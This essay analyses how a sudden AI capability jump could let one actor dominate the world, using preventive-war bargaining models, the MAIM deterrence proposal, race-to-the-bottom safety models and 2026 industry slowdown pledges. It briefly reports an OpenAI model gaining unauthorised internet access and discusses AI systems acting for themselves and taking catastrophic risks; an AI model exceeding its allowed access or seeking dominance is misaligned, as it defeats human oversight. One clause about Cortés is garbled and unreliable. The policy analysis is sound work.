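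Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. The following summer the city's people rose against the Spaniards and drove them out, killing hundreds. A smallpox epidemic then killed many of the inhabitants, including Moctezuma's successor. Cortés returned in 1521 with around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, and took the city after a siege of nearly three months. He had gained men by taking over a larger Spanish expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, although one participant in Grace's group had claimed that the conquistadors won without resupply or reinforcement from the Old World.

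Francisco Pizarro's first victory owed more to surprise. In November 1532 he had 168 men at Cajamarca, in Peru, where the Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war and had a large army camped nearby. When Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed, the Spaniards ambushed the party and captured him. The Incas learned from this, and in 1536 they besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco and destroyed several relief columns in mountain passes where horses were of little use. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

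Better weapons gave the Spaniards a great advantage in battle, but in Mexico they could not hold the capital until disease and an allied army helped them. In Peru, a surprise attack brought down the government in an afternoon but did not end resistance. The two cases are also a biased sample, because other Spaniards with similar weapons failed. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received in Florida in 1521, and only a handful of people survived Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition there a few years later.

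A modern government knows more about AI than Atahualpa knew about the Spaniards when he went unarmed to meet them. It has spies, newspapers and much of the same technology as its rivals, and it would be unlikely to meet a known rival undefended. But a secret jump in capability could leave it unaware of some of what a rival can do. Political divisions would also help an attacker, as they helped Cortés.

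### Knowing and being willing

An actor must know it has a decisive advantage before it can use it. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system can locate all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe the claim and also that China had no decoys or secret reserves the system had missed. He could not test an attack beforehand, and a mistake might lead to the destruction of several American cities. These doubts would remain even if AI improved overnight, because armed forces take much longer to test a new technology and change their plans than a laboratory takes to produce it.

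Keeping its capabilities secret helps an actor launch a surprise attack but makes it harder to threaten a rival, because a threat works only if the rival believes it. For example, to convince a rival that its submarines can be detected, the leader might have to reveal where they are. The rival could then work out how the leader found them and change how it hides them.

The leader must also be willing to attack. Winter-Levy notes that a disarming attack might involve hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, and that moral and political constraints have stopped governments from using all the power they had. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken that restraint, because small warheads might then be enough to destroy missile silos. He estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. If he is right, American restraint in the 1940s may be a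 poor guide to how a future leader would behave. Victory also would not guarantee control. The United States was technologically far superior to its opponents in Vietnam and to the Taliban, but it failed to impose its political aims on either.

Karl Mueller argues, as summarized in the RAND collection, that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. A rival might therefore attack first because it feared an advantage that did not exist. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for rapid changes in its adversaries' AI-enabled forces and make its own AI industry more resilient, instead of relying on reaching advanced AI first.

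### States, companies and AI systems

This section has so far assumed that the leader is a state, which already has armed forces, intelligence agencies and the power to tax. A company has none of these. Its data centres are at known addresses, its staff must obey the law, and its host government can seize its assets. To dominate the world, a company would have to use its AI to overcome that government before any foreign one, or persuade it to cooperate. If the government took over the project, the state would hold any decisive advantage, although it might find the staff's expertise harder to take over than the computers.

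Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI system strong enough to defeat foreign armies could also be used at home. A company, a project leader or part of the security services that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country and might be able to carry out a coup. Confiscation is a good safeguard against a company that is merely rich, but it may fail if the company's AI is already powerful enough to resist. It works best if the government understands what the company has before the company can use it, so an unexpected jump in capability would be dangerous for the host government as well as for foreign rivals.

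Nuclear deterrence relies on an opponent's fear of losing what it already has. A newly built AI system acting for itself may have very little to lose, and it would have no cities or citizens for a rival to threaten. It might still depend on power stations, chip factories and people to run them, so a nuclear war could harm it too. But a system with copies in many places might accept risks that no elected leader would. In Grace's group, one participant suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI system that was not averse to risk might accept it.

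## What rivals do when they expect to be overtaken

A state that learned in advance of a rival's coming jump could repair its software, hide its missile launchers better, build or buy more computers, or demand a share of control in exchange for leaving the project alone. The preparations that Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the United States would also be easier with a warning. This supports Christiano's view that surprise makes dominance more likely.

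In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would have similar expectations. Miles Brundage instead sees the speed of the race as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

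Kreps worries mainly about wars that start from misjudgement. But political scientists have also explained how two states that understand each other perfectly can still fight.

### Why a foreseen shift in power can cause a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger would win a war 60% of the time, and the war would destroy 20 of that value. The stronger state can expect 48 from fighting and the weaker one 32. Any division that gives the stronger state between 48 and 68 is better for both than war.

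States may miss such a bargain because they keep secrets. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan could win might have given away its plan of attack. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan went to war. A government that hid an AI breakthrough could cause the same kind of mistake.

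Fearon's other explanation needs no secrets. It applies when one state is about to become stronger, and it works as follows.

1. Both states know that the rising state will soon have a better chance of winning a war.
2. Once it does, it can demand more, because war will have become a worse alternative for the declining state.
3. To avoid an attack now, the rising state would like to promise that it will not use its new strength this way. But nobody can enforce the promise, and it will have good reason to break it.
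4. The most it can credibly offer is everything in dispute today, plus whatever it would still concede after growing stronger.
5. If that is worth less to the declining state than fighting now, the declining state attacks.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, and partly because both sides agree about how power is changing. Better forecasts could therefore prevent a war like that of 1904 but leave this kind of war possible, or even make it more likely.

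Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but no one could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

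He also describes a way out, which is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI might be a transfer of chips, as long as the rising state could not take them back.

### How large and how fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when such a shift is too large and fast to bargain over. Let M₁ be what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ what the declining state could secure, and V the total value of everything they have to divide, now and in the future. If δ is the value of a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now, bargaining fails when

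δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures the growth in the rising state's power. The right side is the surplus that the two states save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ, and both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d, or Δ > d/(1 − d)

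Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, war would destroy 20 of it, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 70%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 80, which is 56. After the shift, the rising state could get 56 by fighting and would not settle for less, so the declining state could keep at most 44 and therefore attacks now. If the rising state's chance were going up only to 50%, it could insist on 40, and the declining state could keep as much as 60 and would prefer peace. With these numbers, the declining state does better by attacking if the rise is more than 25 percentage points.

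| Share of the total that fighting destroys | Rise in the chance of winning above which bargaining fails |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% | no possible rise is large enough |

The last row helps explain why nuclear powers have tolerated rivals who were catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened.

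Sabotage would usually destroy much less than war, so a smaller rise could justify it. If hacking a rival's data centre destroyed 2% of what was at stake, a rise of just over two points would be enough. If the hack also had a 10% chance of starting a war that destroyed half of everything, the expected loss would be 7%, and the rise would have to be about 7.5 points. These figures overstate the incentive for sabotage, because war in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently, whereas sabotage only delays the rival.

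Speed matters because a state that rises slowly can make large concessions before it is strong. Suppose the same rise from 30% to 70% is spread evenly over several years, and leaders value each year 5% less than the year before. Peace is then possible only if the rise takes nearly five years or longer. At nearly five years, the rising state would have to concede everything in dispute until the rise was complete. In the simple growth model of AI research, the faster of the two intelligence explosions took less than two years.

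Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as territory. A later model by Fearon shows that a state can give up land piece by piece without a war if each piece changes the military balance only slightly. But bargaining can fail over a piece that would suddenly make the other side much stronger, such as one containing a mountain pass. When war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, Powell finds that the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war, the same threshold as before. AI chips resemble the land in this model because another shipment barely changes the balance unless it gives the buyer enough computing power to automate its research.

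All of these calculations assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in the earlier models. A vague warning about AI may therefore provoke rivals less than a precise one, but it is also less useful to anyone preparing a defence.

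### Investments that rivals can and cannot see

In Powell's model of preventive war, the rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. A rival that can see the decision perfectly can threaten to attack before the investment pays off, so the government has no reason to invest, and peace holds.

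Secrecy removes this protection. A government that thinks it can avoid detection may try to finish its weapon before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since the United States justified it largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Suppose a state would lose 30 units of value if a rival's secret project overtook it, and 10 if it launched an attack certain to prevent that. The state expects to gain from attacking whenever it puts the chance that the rival has such a project above one in three. If states attack when the chance is just above one in three, about two attacks in three would hit a rival that had no project. If better hacking tools cut the loss from attacking to 3, the threshold would fall to one in ten, and about nine attacks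 in ten could hit a rival that had no project. Preventive attacks that are more effective and less harmful to the attacker can therefore make the world more dangerous for states that have done nothing.

AI development has features of both models. It is partly ordinary economic growth, which no government would give up because a rival objected, and partly deliberate investment in a few very large projects, which a government could stop. Satellites can find the data centres but cannot show what is running inside, and a better algorithm might multiply a project's abilities without any new buildings. The acceleration at Anthropic, for example, became clear only from the company's internal data.

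### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace, much as Debs and Monteiro's transparent case suggests it could. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

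Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival close to superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it to dominate everyone else. The state will therefore sabotage the project, and a rival that expects this has little reason to start one. They think this deterrence already exists between the AI powers. They expect it to postpone superintelligence, though not for decades, and to give states time to agree on verification.

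They describe a series of escalating attacks that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the training data or hackers quietly disrupt a training run. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They also think a developer could not easily protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

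The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can see a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also argue that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. To protect a facility's secrets, they suggest that AI inspectors could report only whether it was complying, though they admit this idea is speculative. They also want companies to improve their security to keep powerful models away from terrorists, but this would make it harder for rival states to monitor those companies.

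States also need to agree on which projects are unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and they are most concerned about fully autonomous AI research. AI companies could reach that point without crossing a clear line, because they already use AI to assist their researchers and could hand over the remaining work a little at a time. The proposal also lets any rival act on its own judgement, so in practice the most fearful state would decide which projects are unacceptable.

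Timing makes this harder because a state that attacks early may hit a harmless project, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Rivals may also learn of a project's progress months late, when the project is already far more capable than they think. Even well-timed sabotage might only reverse the two sides' positions. If a developer was four months ahead and an attack set it back six months, it would be two months behind the attacker and have the same reason to strike back.

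Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard deterrence as promising overall. They think it could slow AI progress but probably not stop it permanently, and they see the slowdown as an advantage because each side would hold back the other instead of speeding up its own work. They are more worried about escalation. They think the situation would be dangerously unstable if developers protected their projects so well against hackers and other saboteurs that missile strikes were the only threat left.

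To reduce the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make their ladder of responses clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. They also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. These measures would reduce the damage from an attack that both sides understood. They would help less with covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice an attack. Such sabotage can delay a project, but it cannot deter a state that does not know it was attacked from starting another.

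In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller considers how a state could avoid being attacked. It could protect and conceal its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals by sharing information or technology. Threats of retaliation work poorly against hacking, sabotage and assassination because the victim may not know whom to punish. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, concealment could backfire because it leaves rivals to guess. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of attack as a way to control AI and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

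Deterrence might still work against a slow, visible project if both sides have good intelligence on it, and none of these critics has shown otherwise. Deterrence protects least against an abrupt jump that nobody outside the project expects, because rivals who do not know about a project cannot threaten it in time.

### How likely an attack is

Writers who apply this theory to AI disagree about the risk of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* claims that both of Fearon's explanations, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consider a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent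 a rival from gaining one.

That second finding fits Powell's model, because a state with a temporary monopoly expects to lose its advantage as others catch up, which makes it the declining side. News that a follower had nearly closed the gap could therefore provoke the leader, just as news of an approaching breakthrough could provoke the follower.

Leaders will have to make these judgements with poor information. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about advanced AI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unclear size and timing. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Officials who believe that AI may become very powerful have more reason to consider an attack, yet most people would say that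 officials should obviously be told how powerful it may become.

No preventive war has been fought over AI, so the probability of one cannot be estimated from past cases. The theory shows when an attack would make sense for a calculating government, but real governments may be more or less cautious than that.

### Abrupt or gradual, expected or unexpected

The danger depends on both how power changes and whether rivals see the change coming. The main danger in each case is different:

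| | Rivals expect the change | Rivals do not expect the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | A long race in which both sides neglect safety | A hidden lead that rivals discover late, or an attack based on suspicion |
| **Abrupt** | A preventive attack before the jump | Dominance before anyone can respond |

A gradual change that rivals expect is the easiest to manage, because they can adjust their demands and defences as it happens. A gradual change they miss can seem abrupt when they discover it, and they may then have to decide within weeks whether to attack a project that has been growing for years.

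Christiano was worried about a jump that is both abrupt and unexpected. Clear communication would at first make the jump expected, though still abrupt. This makes it less likely that one actor takes over the world unopposed, but gives its rivals a reason to attack while they still can. An early warning is much safer than a late one, because several years' notice would leave time for defences and bargaining, while a few weeks' notice might leave time only for sabotage.

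His claim holds up best for the case he was discussing, a sudden rise in a resource's value. An investor who expects AI research capacity to become more valuable can buy some without threatening anyone. But a government that expects a rival to overtake it cannot buy a share of the rival's army, and the rival may refuse to sell it a share of the AI. Whether a warning makes that government safer therefore depends on what the rival can offer that it could not take back once it was stronger.

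## How coordination between developers and states could lower the risk

A rising state's promise to restrain itself becomes more credible if other states can verify it, or if the state shares its chips and AI before it has pulled ahead. Such agreements could make dominance less likely in several ways, some of which work against each other.

### What an agreement could change

States could agree not to run secret crash programmes and to declare any large AI project. A government confident that its rival had no hidden project would have less reason to start one, or to attack on suspicion.

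An agreement could also reduce the leader's advantage. If capability doubles every month, a developer with a four-month lead is 16 times as capable as its nearest rival. Sharing enough technology to halve that lead would cut the advantage to four times. Slowing everyone down so that capability doubled only every four months would cut it to two times, and the leader would still be four months ahead. Leaders may therefore be more willing to slow down than to share technology. A slowdown would also let governments and safety researchers respond to one advance before the next arrived.

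Rivals could share control of the AI they develop. If several states owned a project jointly, or held stakes in one another's projects, a sudden rise in the value of AI research would enrich all of them. They would still have to stop one member from seizing the project, and states outside the group might fear the group as much as a single leader.

### Unused computing power

A common objection to a pause is that it could make the next jump larger. If developers stopped training bigger models for two years but kept buying chips at the same pace, enough to quadruple the largest possible run each year, the first run after the pause could use 16 times as much computation as the last one before it. If researchers also made algorithms 3.5 times as efficient each year, the effective increase in computation would be nearly 200-fold.

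A two-year pause on large training runs would make progress more abrupt when it ended, because developers could then use the chips and algorithms that had accumulated in the meantime. But the industry would have made those gains anyway, so the pause would not make AI more capable on any given date, and it would give everyone two more years to prepare. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not train on them, and algorithms would improve more slowly without large experiments. An agreement could limit new data centres as well as training, and let developers return to larger runs in steps.

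This reply is weaker if somebody breaks the agreement. The longer a pause lasts, the more unused computing power the first developer to break it can draw on, while its rivals still have their old models. If chips pile up during the pause, that developer could gain a larger lead than it could have in an open race.

### Trading safety for speed

Narrowing the leads between developers has a different drawback, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses with a simple model. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each of the n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

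A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Each extra win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.8 points. The cut also adds one point of risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. Because the gain is bigger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the two are equal. The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, although both teams would have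 been better off staying at 0.8.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general result is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
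| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams always increases the danger. More teams usually increase it too, but can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ (the importance of skill) at 6 and e (hostility) at 0.5, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

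Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If all capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead divided by e, the level of hostility between the teams. If it took more, the second team would have reason to drop its own precautions and overtake it. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1. An agreement that narrows leads without reducing hostility could therefore make an accident more likely, even though it makes dominance less likely.

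The percentages depend on invented units, and nobody knows what µ is for AI. The model also treats the race as a contest for one enormous prize, which is roughly what a jump to dominance would be. If AI advances gradually and the runner-up still does well, e is lower and so is the pressure to cut corners. The paper suggests reducing hostility through shared technology, common aims and joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge.

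### When a moratorium suits both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), argues that states would gain by breaking a moratorium on superintelligence only if their leaders consider the harm from a loss of control small enough, whereas critics of a moratorium usually say that each state would gain by breaking it. In the paper's model, a frontrunner state and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a catastrophe to be far worse than a rival's victory.

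Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1, being dominated is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. At the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but also creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth about 0.70 − 0.12C, so a state does better by keeping to a mutual pause when C is above 1.6.

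A state that expects its rival to race anyway needs a much stronger reason to pause. These are the thresholds for C that the paper's formulas give for two equally capable states:

| Assumptions | A state pauses if its rival does | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |
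| Twice as much uncertainty | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | above 2.9 | above 5.2 |

Roussel and colleagues name three situations, separated by the two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, both states race (Preemption). Between the thresholds, both would prefer to pause together, but each must trust the other to do so (Trust). Above the higher threshold, both pause whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony).

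A large gap in capability produces a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and the other assumptions are those in the table's first row. When C is above about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses even if its rival races, because it would probably win anyway and has little to gain from the extra risk. The laggard races unless C is above about 3.6, so the frontrunner's example may not persuade it to pause.

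The model is less applicable to a real moratorium than the paper's title suggests. In its equations, one state always builds superintelligence, even when both pause, so "pausing" means building it with perfect safety rather than agreeing not to build it. The paper describes the uncertainty as being about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model it is about which state will win. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor that makes one decision, which the paper lists as a limitation.

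The outcome in the model depends on how bad leaders believe a loss of control would be. As evidence that this estimate is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, the safety institutes that governments began founding in November 2023, and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The polls measure public fears, but heads of government make the decision, and some may value the potential gains from superintelligence differently.

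### What makes developers cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) find that competing companies are more likely to take care, on the understanding that others will too, if they trust one another, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little if others do not reciprocate, gain little by exploiting others' restraint, and lose a lot if everyone races.

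Suppose, for example, that a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both hold back, 8 if it races while its rival holds back, 4 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. It should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will too. If a government compensated the company for part of its loss, so that holding back alone was worth 3, a chance above one in three would be enough. But if racing while its rival held back were worth 12, the company would race however much it trusted its rival.

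Askell and colleagues note that being first would be especially valuable if AI capabilities changed discontinuously, but they caution that being first is often no advantage. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. One of their proposals is to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development. If companies wrongly believed that the first to reach some level of AI would win everything, correcting that belief would make cooperation easier without any new law.

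### Pledges and letters

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building general AI first. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Keeping this promise would mean one fewer team competing at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and a company about to lose has a strong incentive to find fault with the winner's values.

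In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Since the leading companies are usually only months apart, this exception could apply most of the time. States behave the same way in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a clear frontrunner pauses far more readily than one of two evenly matched states.

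*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, while competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

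The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which may be why so many people could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines valued the statement mainly because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters in the Trust situation, where a company willing to slow down may still race because it does not know that its rivals are willing too.

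### Amodei's September essay and the responses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July statement and asked for more in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other is a July test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

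He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from jointly restricting what they produce.

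*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk did not expect research to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding capabilities might prevent misuse, but it would make surprise more likely by widening the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about.

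Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected AI guardrails and vowed never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he nevertheless published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. A company that broke them would risk its reputation but no legal penalty.

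### Delays and waiting periods

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their AI development. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, and said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November, Anthropic announced it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

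*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week training delay is "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is close to GPT-6 Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, which was seven weeks of progress. But Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

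Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines a law for the most advanced developers. Its most novel element would slow self-improvement by requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers this to caps on computing power but proposes no specific thresholds.

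Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own. How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. If that model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait loses the company a little over two days of progress, and a 90-day wait loses it 15. If the model doubles the pace, the same waits lose 7 and 45 days, so the limit has more effect as the feedback loop gets stronger, when it matters most. If each model had to help build the next, a company could also produce at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

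A company could weaken such a rule by releasing its improvements in steps too small to count as a much more capable model. The rule also restricts the use of AI in research but not its development, and Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was likely if a restriction of this kind ended. A fixed wait of 90 days limits that danger because each model is put to use before a large stock of unused capability can build up. An indefinite ban that was later lifted all at once would allow that buildup.

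On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew. Such limits could let rivals catch up if the leader had to stop at each level until it could show adequate safeguards, whereas a waiting period for everyone would slow the whole field without changing the order of developers.

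Others want to stop the race altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the objection about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that excludes China, and thinks Amodei should say whether he would support one that included everybody.

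Amodei would also keep restricting chip sales to China while seeking an agreement with it. The two aims are compatible if a bigger American lead gives American companies more time for safety. But China might see that lead as a reason to race harder, like the laggard in Subversion, and China would gain little from an agreement that preserved it.

The voluntary measures are real concessions, but they are recent, short and easy to reverse, and Anthropic describes its own as experiments. Not all competitors have slowed down. The day before Anthropic's announcement, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credited progress in recursive self-improvement for faster releases of Gemini models, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026).

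### What inspectors could check

Anthropic has argued that a credible slowdown needs an international agreement whose members can verify one another's compliance, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) reports. The members would also have to agree on what triggers the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the restrictions end.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to check. Very few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and later confirm where they are. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Smugglers can still move chips, and a state could spread them among many small sites, but a secret project would have trouble matching the largest projects that operate openly.

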